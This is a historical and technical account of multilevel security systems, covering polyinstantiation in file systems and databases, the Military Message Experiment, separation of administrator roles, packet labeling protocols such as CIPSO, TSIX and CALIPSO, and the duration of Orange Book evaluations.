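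Karger was right about the transfers. NetTop's inventors designed the Regrader before anyone had deployed NetTop, HAP's plans included moving data between levels, and Forcepoint's customer bought a guard along with its thin clients. But guards don't remove the duplicate copies. He was wrong about small computers, though, because extra PCs had drawbacks besides their price. Central Command had run short of space and power, and thousands of users elsewhere accepted isolation to get rid of extra machines.

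The main argument for isolation is that people can keep using their existing software. NetTop's users kept Windows and its applications unchanged, whereas earlier attempts to combine Microsoft programs with systems such as Trusted Solaris had been too slow and awkward, according to Meushaw and Simard. Isolation also means that less code has to handle labels correctly. An encryption program in a Secret virtual machine manages only Secret data and keys, and developers can replace it without changing programs at other levels.

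A lot of code may still have to be secure. A serious flaw in NetTop's Linux host could have exposed every level at once, just as a flaw in a labeled kernel could. Karger objected to the NSA's description of NetTop as "high assurance" because SELinux was so complex that it would probably never earn a high rating. Meushaw and Simard reply that the host ran no user programs and could not be reached from any network, which gave attackers fewer ways in. They concede that NetTop offered less assurance than the NSA's traditional products, but defend it as much safer than the ordinary commercial systems that agencies would otherwise have used.

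## What labels demanded of application programs and administrators

NetTop's users could keep their Windows programs because everything in each virtual machine had the same classification. On a labeled operating system, a program shares directories, mailboxes and databases with programs running at other labels, including other copies of itself. Most programs are written as though they can see everything in these shared places and write to them, but labels restrict both.

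### Two programs and one file name

UNIX programs keep scratch files in a shared directory called `/tmp`. Suppose a word processor always saves unfinished work there as `draft`. An analyst runs it at Secret, and a clerk at Unclassified.

The first failure comes before the clerk logs in. If `/tmp` has an Unclassified label, adding a file name to it counts as writing down, so the system refuses the analyst's request. The word processor's authors never expected that refusal, and the program may simply stop. Suppose the system therefore makes an exception and lets programs at any label create files in `/tmp`. The analyst's program creates `draft`, and then the clerk's program tries to do the same. The system has three choices:

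- It can refuse. The clerk's program then knows that a file it cannot see exists, which gives a Trojan horse at Secret a covert channel.
- It can let the clerk's file replace the analyst's, which destroys Secret work without warning either of them.
- It can keep both files and show each program the one at its own label.

Only the third choice, called polyinstantiation, protects both the secret and the analyst's work. The term comes from SeaView, a research project on multilevel databases.

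Trusted versions of UNIX used multilevel directories, which worked like the hidden home directories on Trusted Solaris. When a Secret program opened `/tmp/draft`, the kernel added the name of the hidden Secret directory to the path, so the program needed no changes.

Linux does the substitution at login, through a module called `pam_namespace`:

1. The administrator lists the directories that need several copies and chooses what separates the copies, such as the user's name and level.
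2. When a user logs in, the module gives the session its own view of the directory tree.
3. The module finds or creates the directory for that user and level, and attaches it in place of `/tmp` in that view.
4. Every program in the session then finds that directory at `/tmp`.

Separate copies do not close every channel between the two programs. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* points out that a high-level process can also signal by changing the amount of free disk space, and the hidden directories usually share a disk.

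### What still broke

Polyinstantiation stopped programs from colliding, but it also hid files that they needed to share.

Home directories were the most visible case. A user had a separate copy of the directory at each label, each with its own settings file, so a setting changed at Unclassified kept its old value at Secret. Trusted Solaris let users list startup files for the system to copy or link from one label to another, but the user had to know which files each program read.

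Lock files caused subtler errors. Many programs create a small file while they use a shared resource, and other programs wait until that file disappears. If a Secret program and an Unclassified one share a modem, each creates its lock file in a different hidden directory, and both treat the modem as free. A Secret program that reads an Unclassified mailbox cannot create a lock in the Unclassified directory, so the mailbox may change during the read. The event counts in the Naval Postgraduate School's storage system solved the mailbox problem, but only for programs written to use them.

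Scheduled jobs run when nobody is logged in, so the scheduler has to store the label at which the user submitted each job. Linux's `crontab` command has an option that adds the user's current level to the job file. The scheduler must also be able to start programs at any of those labels, which an ordinary program cannot do.

Backup and mail delivery need similar powers. A backup program has to read every hidden copy of every directory and restore each file with the right label. A mail server that receives messages at several labels has to write to several mailboxes. In Trusted Extensions, Sun avoided giving one mail server access to every label by running a separate server in each labeled zone.

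### One flight with two destinations

The same conflict arises within a single database table. Each row has a primary key, a value that identifies it, and an ordinary database rejects a second row with the same key. In a table of flights keyed by flight number, an Unclassified scheduler might enter Guam as the destination of flight 31, while a planner working at Secret knows that the aircraft is going to Okinawa.

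If the planner replaces Guam with Okinawa, uncleared users can read the secret. If the database raises the row's label to Secret, the flight vanishes from their screens, which also tells them something. If it refuses the change, the planner cannot record the truth. The database therefore keeps two rows:

| Flight | Destination | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | Guam | Unclassified |
| 31 | Okinawa | Secret |

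The scheduler sees only the first row, and the planner sees both. The result is the same if the planner enters Okinawa first, because the database cannot reject the scheduler's Guam entry without revealing that a hidden row exists.

The database could also keep the secret with a simpler rule, refusing any Secret entry that clashed with an Unclassified one and letting Unclassified entries overwrite Secret ones. Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues reviewed the problem for the National Computer Security Center in *NCSC Technical Report* (1996). They reject this rule as a general solution because cleared users would lose some data and be unable to enter other data.

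### SeaView's extra rows

SeaView's designers made the label part of the key, so that "31, Unclassified" and "31, Secret" identified different rows. They also gave every field its own label. Suppose the table includes each flight's purpose, which is training according to the Unclassified row. The planner changes the purpose to surveillance and the destination to Okinawa, both at Secret. Under SeaView's original rules, the planner's one change produces three new rows:

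| Flight | Purpose | Destination | Label of row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | Training (U) | Guam (U) | Unclassified |
| 31 | Training (U) | Okinawa (S) | Secret |
| 31 | Surveillance (S) | Guam (U) | Secret |
| 31 | Surveillance (S) | Okinawa (S) | Secret |

The two middle rows describe missions that nobody planned. They appear because SeaView treated the fields as independent and stored every combination of their values. If each of *k* fields has a different value at each of *n* levels, one flight needs *n*<sup>*k*</sup> rows. With two fields and the four standard levels, a Top Secret user sees 16 rows for one flight.

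Sushil Jajodia and Ravi Sandhu proposed dropping the rule that created the extra rows. Members of the SeaView team later suggested applying it only when a user changed the fields in separate operations, but did not build this into their prototype.

Dropping the rule does not make the remaining rows easier to interpret. Two rows for flight 31 could mean one flight with a cover story, two flights with the same number, or a typing error. Blaustein and colleagues use a table of starships to show how quickly the ambiguity grows. The Unclassified row for the *Enterprise* has it exploring Talos. An operator learns from Secret information that the ship will be spying, but mistakenly enters this at Top Secret. A second operator, working at Secret, changes the destination to Rigel. The table now has three rows for the ship, and none gives its real mission, spying at Rigel. An uncleared clerk then registers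 a supply ship called the *Defiant*, unaware that a secret warship already has that name. If an enemy attacks Talos, a commander cannot tell from the table which ships are there.

### Cover stories and ways to forbid duplicates

Some researchers concluded that a database should keep two versions of an entry only when a cleared user asks for a cover story. A blank field can give a secret away. Ground crews who load a heavy crate will wonder why the cargo field is empty, but a dull, plausible entry satisfies them. Deliberate cover stories also prevent most accidental duplicates. But somebody has to invent each story and keep it consistent with what uncleared people can observe, and cleared readers still need to know which version is true.

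Trusting the highest label works if the labels are in a single order, but compartments have no order. One proposal let the administrator rank the compartments separately for each topic, which added another table to maintain. The database would then use one compartment's data on cargo and another's on destinations.

The other approach is to prevent duplicates altogether, and Blaustein and colleagues describe three ways to do so for whole rows:

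- **Make every key Unclassified.** Anyone can then see that a flight exists, so a flight whose existence is secret has to go in a separate table.
- **Divide the keys by label.** Flights 1 to 499 might be Unclassified and the rest Secret. The database can reject a scheduler's flight 600 without revealing anything, because it rejects every such number. But a flight that becomes secret needs a new number.
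- **Send all new entries through a cleared user.** A trusted program checks for clashes and writes the row at the lower label. This slows down data entry, and a refusal still tells the uncleared user a little.

Sandhu and Jajodia (1991) introduced a special value, "restricted," for single fields. To change one field, the planner has to log in twice, first at Unclassified to replace Guam with "restricted" and then at Secret to enter Okinawa. Ordinary Unclassified users can no longer change the field, so no second version can arise. They can tell that the destination is classified, but the planner chose to reveal that, and a Trojan horse at Secret cannot use the procedure to send them anything.

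The Air Mobility Command, whose predecessor had asked for a multilevel computer in 1970, used a Global Decision Support System that allowed one row per flight at each of two levels, Unclassified and Secret. The Secret row held only the fields that differed, and the system combined the two rows for cleared users, with Secret values taking priority. This avoided most of the confusion but broke a basic database operation, combining tables in a query. If only one of two tables had a Secret row for the flight, the Secret information disappeared from the answer. The developers had to write their own trusted software to combine tables outside the database.

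Commercial database products left customers to handle most of the problems caused by polyinstantiation. Informix and Sybase always included the label in the key, and gave customers no way to turn polyinstantiation off and no tools for cleaning up unwanted duplicates. Oracle let designers choose whether to include the label in each table's key, but they could not remove it later. Oracle also offered a mode in which the database had no exemption from the operating system's label rules. This reduced the amount of code that had to be trusted, but it made duplicates unavoidable because an Unclassified copy of the database could not read Secret rows to check for clashes.

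### The Military Message Experiment

Electronic mail was a harder test of the Bell-LaPadula rules, because an officer may read a Secret message, answer an Unclassified one and forward a Confidential one within a few minutes. The Navy, DARPA and the US Pacific Command tested electronic mail between May 1977 and September 1979. They wanted faster communication because slow delivery of critical messages had worsened the crises over the USS *Liberty* and the USS *Pueblo* in the late 1960s.

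*Military Message Experiment* (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, 1982) describes how operations staff at the command's headquarters in Hawaii used 25 terminals connected to a PDP-10 computer in a Top Secret facility. They read, filed, drafted, reviewed and sent real military messages with SIGMA, a program from the University of Southern California. The PDP-10 had no security kernel, so SIGMA's designers made the program restrict users as a kernel would have, although a skilled attacker could have got around the restrictions. The experiment could therefore test what it was like to work under the rules, but not how well they protected information.

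SIGMA divided the screen into windows, each with its own level. One set of lights on the terminal showed the level of the window the user was typing in, and another showed the highest level anywhere on the screen. SIGMA ran a separate process for each level the user could work at. Each process could read at its own level and below but write only at its own.

*Design of a Message Processing System for a Multilevel Secure Environment* (Ames and Oestreicher, 1978) explains where the rules interfered with ordinary work, for example when an officer searching a Secret file for messages about a certain port finds an Unclassified one that needs correcting.

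1. The search runs at Secret because the file is Secret, so the list of results is Secret too.
2. The officer selects the Unclassified message from the list.
3. Only an Unclassified process can change that message, but the Secret process cannot tell it which message the officer selected, because that would be writing down.
4. The officer has to read the message's identification number off the screen and type it into the Unclassified window.

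By typing the number, the officer sends to the lower level the same information that the rule stopped the program from sending. Ames and Oestreicher concluded that the system might as well pass the number directly, provided that it sent only a small, fixed amount of data and the user first pressed a special key.

A mail program's reply command normally copies the addressees, subject and references from the original message. This also counts as writing down if the original is Secret and the reply is Unclassified. One early design followed the rules strictly, so it could not offer the command for such replies, and users said this was unacceptable.

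SIGMA's designers therefore added a trusted process that could break the no-write-down rule to pass message numbers down, report to the Unclassified process that a command had finished, lower the classification of text, and release outgoing messages. To lower the classification of text, the user had to review it on the screen 19 lines at a time. Releasing a message needed an exemption because the military network treated message headers as unclassified, even on Secret messages.

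Wilson and colleagues judged the relaxed version tolerable and concluded that designers could build an acceptable message system on a kernel. Interviews at the end of the experiment support this only in part. Few users understood the security rules, the lights or the confirmation key, and many considered the key a needless bother. Wilson and colleagues attributed this to staff turnover, the secure building and users' complete trust in the computer. But the key was the main check on the trusted process. A user who presses it out of habit may approve a leak, though requiring a press each time still limits how much a malicious program can send.

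### How trusted processes accumulated

Later designers took exceptions like SIGMA's for granted. *Implementing message systems in multilevel secure environments* (1982) compared 16 designs, and one of the main differences between them was how they would depart from the Bell-LaPadula model for users' convenience.

Each exemption was reasonable, but a working site needed many of them. Besides the print spooler and backup program, it might have a job scheduler, a mail server, a message program's trusted process, and a database that checked for duplicates across labels. Wilson and colleagues estimated that a program like SIGMA contained about half a million instructions, far too many to verify, so SIGMA's designers put the exempt functions in a separate process. A developer who did not separate these functions had to ask the site to exempt the whole application.

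### Splitting up the administrator

Many of the exempt programs were administrators' tools. On ordinary UNIX the administrator uses the superuser account, root. Labels would give little protection if one careless or dishonest administrator could ignore them all, so the Orange Book included requirements for "trusted facility management," the way people configure and run a secure system.

*A Guide to Understanding Trusted Facility Management* (Gligor, 1989), written for the National Computer Security Center, sets out the rules for separating administrative roles. Classes C1 to B1 had no such rules. Class B2 required a system to support separate operator and administrator functions, so that the person who mounted tapes could not also change users' clearances. The evaluators' complaint about administrator roles in Multics concerned this requirement. Class B3 also separated security work from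 other administration. Administrators had to take a distinct step, which the system logged, before they could act as security administrator, and in that role they could do little besides security work.

The rules for administrators were mainly meant to protect against malicious code. Any program an administrator runs gets the administrator's powers, so a Trojan horse in a game or a text editor could rewrite the table of clearances. Gligor therefore wanted administrators to run only trusted programs in their official roles and to use a separate account for everything else.

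Gligor also recommended a finer division than the Orange Book required:

| Role | Work | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security administrator | Sets clearances and the label ranges of devices; changes the labels of files | The system logs every action |
| Auditor | Chooses which events to log, reads the logs, and sets the delays that slow covert channels | Separate from every other role |
| Secure operator | Starts and stops the machine; mounts labeled tapes and disks | Can change a device's label only within the security administrator's range |
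| Account administrator | Handles billing and usage statistics | Cannot change clearances |
| Operator | Backs up users' disks and adjusts storage limits | Has few special privileges |
| System programmer | Installs and repairs the trusted computing base | Outranks every other role, and some actions may escape the log |

A malicious program could leak a secret by encoding it in the amounts billed to users, so Gligor wanted everything the account administrator printed to carry the system's highest label. The audit log also needed a high label, ideally one above all the site's data, so that the label rules would keep everyone except the auditor from reading it.

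Compartmented mode workstations and Solaris had already divided root's powers into separate privileges, and roles grouped those privileges by job. On Solaris, a role is an account that nobody can log in to directly. Administrators log in under their own names and then take on the role, so the log still shows who acted. Gligor insisted on such individual records because people who share a password can blame one another.

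Starting with a 2008 release of Solaris 10, a site using Trusted Extensions could split the job of adding a user between two roles, though it had to set up the division itself. According to Oracle, the system administrator role creates the account but cannot set its password, while the security administrator role sets the password but cannot create accounts. A dishonest system administrator therefore cannot create an account for a fictitious employee and log in to it.

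### The staff this required

Dividing root's powers between roles helps little if one person holds all the roles. Oracle advises sites to have at least two people administer a system with Trusted Extensions "if possible," one for security decisions and one for everything else. Solaris still lets a small site give both roles to the same employee.

These people are also expensive to recruit. Most administrators can reach data at every label, so Gligor required them to hold clearances for the most sensitive data on the machine, even if most of its users did not need them. In Trusted Extensions, only roles cleared for all labels could connect to the management console in the global zone, where most administration took place. A site with two roles needs more than two such people to cover nights, holidays and illness.

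Labels also made more work for administrators. Someone had to find accidental duplicates in a multilevel database and decide which row was right. That person had to be cleared to see every version and know enough about the flights to recognize the correct one. Standard database tools could also fail or give wrong results when two rows had the same key, so administrators had to check each new tool before installing it.

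### What role separation does against an insider

Separate roles help most by limiting the damage from mistakes and stolen passwords. An intruder who gets an operator's password can stop the machine or mount the wrong tape, but cannot raise anyone's clearance. The protection is one-way, because an administrator can always log in as an operator.

A dishonest security administrator is much harder to stop. Administrators lower files' labels as part of their job, and the system cannot detect when they do so improperly. The main safeguard is an auditor who reads the log afterward. Gligor warns that someone who is both administrator and auditor could misuse the first role and use the second to erase the evidence, but the Orange Book did not require a system to separate the two roles, even at A1. It also did not require a search for covert channels in administrators' programs, on the grounds that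 the site had vetted its administrators and someone had reviewed the code.

The software does not reliably constrain system programmers, because they can replace the code that enforces the labels. They do some of their work before the audit programs have loaded, so the log may not show it. Gligor suggests that they work on a separate machine with no classified data, or only while the main system is shut down for maintenance. Another suggestion is a login procedure that admits a system programmer only if a second one logs in at the same time. This stops an insider who acts alone, provided the second programmer watches closely enough to recognize a harmful change.

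## Carrying labels across a network with CIPSO and TSIX

Label checks and separate administrator roles work only on the machine that enforces them. When a Secret process sends a file to another computer, the ordinary packets that carry it don't show that their contents are Secret. The receiving computer needs the label, must interpret it as the sender did, and needs protection against anyone changing it in transit. Engineers tried putting a label in each packet's header, where routers can also read it, and sending a longer description of the sending process along with the data.

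### The Defense Department's packet label

The Internet Protocol (IP) allows a packet's header to include extra fields called options. *U.S. Department of Defense Security Options for the Internet Protocol* (Kent, 1991) specified one for military networks. The document is usually called RFC 1108, after its number in the series in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes its standards.

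| Field | Size | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type | 1 byte | 130 |
| Length | 1 byte | Length of the whole option |
| Level | 1 byte | A code for Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret |
| Authority flags | Usually 1 byte | One bit for each body whose rules protect the data, such as the NSA |

For a Secret packet protected under NSA rules, the option is the four bytes 10000010 00000100 01011010 00010000. The codes for any two levels differ in at least four bits, so noise on the line is unlikely to turn one level into another.

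This option has no room for categories. A companion option, type 133, could carry them, but an agency first had to get its format approved and published. Computer makers that wanted customers outside the Pentagon needed something more general.

### A CIPSO label, byte by byte

The Trusted Systems Interoperability Group (TSIG), a forum of computer makers, proposed the Commercial IP Security Option, or CIPSO. The IETF's *Commercial IP Security Option (CIPSO 2.2)* (1992) describes the format and takes much of its content from earlier work by Gary Winiger of Sun.

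Take the label (Secret, {Nuclear, Crypto}). Suppose a group of sites has registered as domain 7 and has numbered Secret as level 5, Nuclear as category 2 and Crypto as category 9. The option is then 12 bytes long:

| Field | Bytes | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option type | 1 | 134 |
| Option length | 1 | 12 |
| Domain of interpretation | 4 | 7 |
| Tag type | 1 | 1 |
| Tag length | 1 | 6 |
| Alignment | 1 | 0 |
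| Level | 1 | 5 |
| Category bits | 2 | 00100000 01000000 |

The category bits are numbered from 0 at the left, so bits 2 and 9 are on. The alignment byte moves the category bits to an even byte position, where many routers can process them faster. It carries no information itself.

An IPv4 header has room for at most 40 bytes of options. The first three fields take six bytes and the next four take another four, which leaves 30 for categories. How many fit depends on the tag type:

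- **Type 1** uses one bit per category, so it can represent 30 × 8 = 240 categories, numbered 0 to 239.
- **Type 2** lists each category as a two-byte number. Only 15 fit, but their numbers can go up to 65,534.
- **Type 5** lists ranges of categories at four bytes each, so seven ranges fit. A label with every category from 100 to 900 needs only one.

These limits mattered because some operating systems allowed far more categories than others. *Recommendations and a Plan of Action for Standardized Security Labeling* (Ross, Welke and colleagues, 1995) lists 128 for Sun's Trusted Solaris, 1,024 for AT&T's System V/MLS and 11,761 for IBM's MVS/ESA. A label with 20 scattered categories numbered above 239 fits none of the three formats, so the sending host has to discard the packet.

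### How two hosts match numbers to names

The same number can mean different levels at different sites. SGI, in its manual for the labeled system Trusted IRIX/CMW, gives the example of two groups of computers:

| Level | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclassified | 0 | 10 |
| Confidential | 10 | 20 |
| Secret | 20 | 30 |
| Top Secret | 30 | 40 |

If someone connects the two networks, Secret data leaves group A with the number 20 and arrives in group B as Confidential, a lower level, even though both groups' software works as designed.

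CIPSO uses domains of interpretation so that hosts agree on what the numbers in a label mean. Each domain has an authority that gives its hosts a table matching numbers to names. The receiving host looks up the packet's level and categories in the table for that domain, and discards the packet if it doesn't recognize the domain. A gateway between two domains must be able to translate labels from one to the other. The authority can keep its table secret from everyone else, since the names may be sensitive.

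Trusted IRIX implemented only domain 3, which each machine interpreted using its local table. Two Trusted IRIX networks with different tables would both mark their packets as domain 3, so the mistake in SGI's example could still occur between them. SGI advised administrators to keep the label file identical on every machine.

### What TSIX added

To decide whether to allow a request, a file server may need the user's identity and the privileges of the user's program as well as a level and categories, and 40 bytes cannot hold all of that. TSIG's second protocol, Trusted Security Information Exchange (TSIX), sent the additional attributes in a separate header at the front of the data. These attributes could include an integrity label, an information label, an access control list and the identity to record in the audit log.

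Suppose an analyst's program connects to a database on another machine:

1. For each attribute that they require, the two hosts look for a translation table they have in common. If they find none and have no suitable default, they do not communicate.
2. The sending host replaces each attribute, such as the label TOP SECRET or the analyst's account name, with a 32-bit number called a token.
3. It places the tokens in a header before the program's data.
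4. The receiving host's trusted software removes the header, converts the tokens to local values and fills in missing attributes from its defaults.
5. If a required attribute is still missing, the host closes the connection. Otherwise, it checks whether the database may receive the data.

The tables could match one person's accounts on two machines even if the account names differed. Privileges were harder to match because each vendor had divided the superuser's powers differently. SGI called translation between vendors' privileges "frequently difficult or impossible" and recommended relying on defaults.

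Hosts could use TSIX and a packet label together. In an example from Ross and colleagues, two hosts communicate through a router that recognizes only the RFC 1108 option. The hosts put that option in the IP header for the router and send the full set of attributes in the TSIX header, which the router ignores.

### Why TSIX faded

TSIX came out of the Defense Intelligence Agency's work on compartmented mode workstations. According to Casey Schaufler of SGI, the agency's original protocol, DNSIX, proved impossible to implement (Schaufler 1999, *tsix*). The company SecureWare revised it with the agency's help and sold the result as MSIX. After running out of buyers, SecureWare gave control of the specification to TSIG, which renamed it TSIX.

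TSIG received its charter in April 1990. Its members included Cray, Data General, Digital, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Oracle, the Santa Cruz Operation, SecureWare and Sun, and Schaufler also lists SGI. These companies were most of the industry that sold labeled systems, but agreeing on a specification did not keep their products compatible. Habibulin (1999), in *tsix*, quotes a November 1999 message in which Schaufler wrote that everyone still used TSIX, but "slightly differently." A week later Pace (1999), in *tsix*, reported that Hewlett-Packard's trusted system still used TSIX, but that nobody had tried connecting that system to other vendors' systems in a long time.

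Sun had meanwhile developed a variant called TSOL for traffic between its own machines. Oracle explains that TSOL sent attributes in Sun's binary form, so the hosts did not need tokens. According to Oracle's *Differences Between Trusted Solaris 8 Software and Solaris Trusted Extensions*, Sun dropped TSIX and TSOL but kept CIPSO when it replaced Trusted Solaris with Trusted Extensions. Hosts no longer exchanged privileges or user identities this way.

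The Defense Department was also losing interest. Ross and colleagues, writing for the Defense Information Systems Agency, noted that the department had adopted a security architecture that grouped data by mission rather than by ordered levels. They advised against further investment in label standards that did not fit the new architecture.

### One label for an unlabeled neighbor

Most computers and printers do not send labels. A labeled host can still communicate with them if an administrator assigns each one a default label. RFC 1108 and CIPSO both allow a default for a whole network port, and Trusted IRIX also allowed one for a single address or a range of addresses.

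For example, an administrator might assign Unclassified to an ordinary PC. The labeled host then treats everything from the PC as Unclassified, and only an Unclassified process can exchange data with the PC. If the administrator assigns Secret to a file server, the host treats every file from that server as Secret, even files that contain nothing sensitive. SGI suggests that a site could also treat every user of an unlabeled machine as a guest with no privileges.

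Trusted Extensions could carry traffic between two unlabeled machines across a labeled network. It added a label when a packet entered, used the label to choose a route, and removed it when the packet left.

The default label depends only on the administrator's table and the wiring. If someone moves the Unclassified PC's cable to a machine that holds Secret files, the labeled host will accept those files as Unclassified. The Distribution Console in Trusted Thin Client relies on the same kind of assignment, giving each network card one classification.

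### Forged labels, dropped packets and an expired draft

The packet label has no cryptographic protection. Kent states that only the IP checksum protects it in transit, and anyone can recalculate a checksum. In the CIPSO example above, an attacker on the network path could change the level byte from 5 to the domain's number for Unclassified and clear the category bits. The receiving host would then deliver Secret data to an Unclassified program.

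Sites therefore had to protect the network itself. SGI required them to secure the cables and connection points, and to connect only machines they trusted to enforce the policy or had cleared for the network's highest label. BLACKER avoided this weakness by encrypting traffic between hosts.

Labeled packets also have trouble crossing networks that the sender does not control. Some IP options have caused security problems, so firewalls commonly block packets that contain any IP options (Bortzmeyer, 2014, *RFC 7126*). The problem was common enough for the IETF to publish *Recommendations on Filtering of IPv4 Packets Containing IPv4 Options* (Gont, Atkinson and Pignataro, 2014), which advises on which options to block and explains what breaks when a network drops them.

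Routing by label was also difficult. Kent wanted routers to send each packet only over paths with enough protection, but the protocols routers use to share routes did not include labels. The first release of Trusted Extensions supported only fixed routes that an administrator entered by hand.

CIPSO never became an RFC. The draft expired on January 15, 1993, and the IETF lists it as inactive. Under the terms on its opening page, it may be cited only as work in progress. Vendors implemented parts of it anyway. Trusted Solaris sent only tag type 1, while Trusted IRIX supported types 1 and 2 and added private tags for integrity labels and user identities.

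Trusted Solaris only partly supported RFC 1108, even though it was a finished standard. The system could apply only one fixed RFC 1108 label to all its traffic with a given host, which Oracle acknowledges fell short of the specification. RFC 1108 now has "Historic" status in the RFC series.

### NetLabel and CALIPSO

Linux handles packet labels through NetLabel, a part of the kernel that works with SELinux and Smack. NetLabel supports CIPSO and default labels for unlabeled hosts. Paul Moore, then at Hewlett-Packard, added the expired IETF draft of CIPSO to the Linux documentation in August 2006, and it was still there in Linux 6.18, released in November 2025.

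CIPSO can carry the level and categories of an SELinux label, but not the type. Red Hat uses 1,024 categories, and any label that includes a category numbered above 239 has to use tag type 2 or 5.

IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, has its own packet label, CALIPSO. *Common Architecture Label IPv6 Security Option (CALIPSO)* (StJohns, Atkinson and Thomas, 2009) defines it in RFC 5570, an informational document rather than a standard. IPv6 allows much longer options than IPv4, so a CALIPSO label can hold well over 1,000 categories. An earlier IETF draft described two decades of "limited deployment" for packet labels, mostly on internal government and military networks. It also mentioned banks that used multilevel systems to keep investment bankers' information from traders.

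Linux has included CALIPSO since 2016, using code by Moore and Davies (*CALIPSO*). But the label travels in an IPv6 extension header, and some networks block those too. *Recommendations on the Filtering of IPv6 Packets Containing IPv6 Extension Headers* (Gont and Liu, 2022) gives network operators similar advice for IPv6.

### Labeled IPsec and labeled NFS

Labeled IPsec ties the label to the connection instead of putting it in each packet. IPsec is the standard way to encrypt and authenticate IP traffic. Two hosts that use it first agree on keys, and in the labeled version they also agree on a label. The receiver gives that label to every packet that passes the connection's cryptographic check, so an attacker without the keys cannot change it. The packets also carry no IP option that a firewall might reject.

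Hosts using labeled IPsec need a separate connection for each label, and routers between them cannot read the label. Linux has supported labeled IPsec since 2006. It gives each connection a full SELinux label, so both hosts need compatible policies. The IETF standardized the negotiation of these labels only in October 2023, as RFC 9478.

The label on a packet or connection does not give the label of each file on a shared server. NFS, the usual way for UNIX machines to share files, originally had no field for file labels, so SGI used its own extension. NFS version 4.2, which the IETF published in 2016, added a standard field for each file's label, and Linux supports it. The standard lets a server store the labels and leave enforcement to the client machines. If the server does this, an intruder who takes over a client's kernel can read any file that the server's ordinary permissions allow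 that client to fetch, whatever the file's label.

Linux still had all these mechanisms in 2026, though probably few machines used them.

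## How long evaluations took and how far products fell behind

An Orange Book rating applied to one version of the software on specific hardware. It could take years to get, and by then the vendor was often selling something newer. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) pointed out that none of the ratings the NCSC had given to computers covered network software. Connecting a rated computer to a network voided its rating and added security-critical code that nobody had evaluated.

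### From first letter to listing

The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988), a guide for vendors, sets out the process:

1. The company contacts the NSA and files a certificate about any foreign interests in its business.
2. It sends four copies of a proposal, with a technical description, a target class, a financial report and a forecast of installations over the next five years.
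3. The NSA considers whether the government needs the product, whether the company can deliver it, and whether enough evaluators are free.
4. If the NSA accepts, the two sides sign a memorandum of understanding. The company agrees to supply the information that evaluators need, and the NSA agrees to give guidance and protect trade secrets.
5. In the preliminary phase, evaluators study the design on paper and write an assessment that names a likely class. A review board of senior experts checks that the team has applied the Orange Book consistently and that the product is ready.
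6. In the formal phase, the company must stop changing the release under evaluation. The center announces the evaluation publicly.
7. The evaluators compare the hardware, software and documents with each requirement. They test the security features and, for the classes that call for it, try to break in.
8. The center publishes a final report and adds the product to its Evaluated Products List.

The company's documents had to be complete enough for a new team that knew nothing about the product to reach the right conclusion from them alone.

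The center did not charge for evaluations, but vendors paid for the design changes, documents, tests and staff. Honeywell's federal systems division funded the Multics work. Earl Boebert, who managed it, recalls in Van Vleck's history that the company's Phoenix division charged so much for the Multics developers' time that he hired a separate team. Honeywell also paid Olin Sibert to teach the evaluators how Multics worked internally, before he became the government's consultant on the same evaluation.

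Vendors later faced more checks before an evaluation. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures*, in use in 1998, describe a review of the product's market share and the company's finances, a technical assessment, and an intensive review by a larger team. The product and its documents had to be complete before the evaluation started. This moved much of the work ahead of the official start date, so later evaluations may look shorter than they were.

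### Durations and version lag

| System and class | Start | Rating | Time taken | Version rated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCOMP, A1 | Summer 1982, when Honeywell asked for an evaluation | December 1984 | About two and a half years | STOP 2.1 |
| Multics, B2 | December 1982 | September 1985 (disputed) | 33 months | MR11.0 |
| AT&T System V/MLS, B1 | October 1988, formal phase only | October 1989 | 12 months, plus the preliminary phase | 1.1.2, on UNIX System V 3.1.1 |
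| Trusted XENIX, B2 | Unclear; IBM built the system in the mid-1980s | 1990 or later | Unclear | Two versions, rated separately |
| GEMSOS, A1 | Unclear; in 1988 Gemini expected to finish in 1989 | 1994 | About five years longer than planned | Gemini Trusted Network Processor |

The Multics rating date is disputed because Sibert remembers a certificate in July 1985, which would make the evaluation 31 months long. The final report came out in June 1986, 42 months after the evaluation started, and Honeywell's successor canceled Multics that month. SCOMP's final report also came out after its rating, nine months later.

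The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report of American Telephone and Telegraph System V/MLS* (1989) gives the dates for AT&T's product. AT&T had added labels and auditing to its existing UNIX, and B1 did not require the company to restructure the system. The evaluators therefore had less to examine than they did with Multics or SCOMP, but the formal phase alone still took a year.

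IBM stopped selling its secure version of XENIX, a UNIX system for PCs, and gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a security company. This change of owner happened between the system's construction and its rating, so the years between them do not show how long the evaluation took.

Schaefer recalls that long evaluations left the rated product several maintenance releases behind the version on sale, but he gives no figures for individual products. The length of the formal phase gives a rough minimum for this lag. If AT&T obeyed the rule against changing the release during that phase, its rated software was at least a year old when the report came out.

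Vendors did not always follow that rule. MR11.0, the Multics version that got the rating, included repairs for flaws that evaluators found in 1984, so Honeywell was still changing the product more than a year into the evaluation. Sibert says the same happened in nearly every other evaluation. This reduced the version lag, but evaluators had to study a changing system.

In 1998, the NSA's Dockmaster system still ran Multics, a rated product that its maker had canceled 12 years earlier. The Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1998) explains that the program could not put its website on Dockmaster because Multics lacked the necessary network features.

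According to Lipner's table of results, the center also completed only two to four evaluations a year from 1984 to 1991, including repeat evaluations of the same products. The number peaked at 17 in 1994.

### Ambiguous wording and slow interpretations

Many of the people who wrote and reviewed the Orange Book had worked on computer security since the 1970s and shared a vocabulary, but the evaluators had to apply the text without that background. Class C2, for instance, requires permissions on "named objects," such as files and programs. If a message channel between two programs is also a named object, the vendor has to add permissions and auditing to it.

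Evaluators and vendors argued over such questions in a Dockmaster forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security," a definition that a vendor could not design a product to meet.

Asking the authors did not help much. Schaefer, one of them, writes that they often disagreed about what a phrase meant, although none had noticed any ambiguity while writing it. After August 1983 the center's management also refused to correct the text, because reopening the wording could have delayed its adoption as a Defense Department standard. Schaefer and his colleagues therefore had to defend criteria they knew were flawed.

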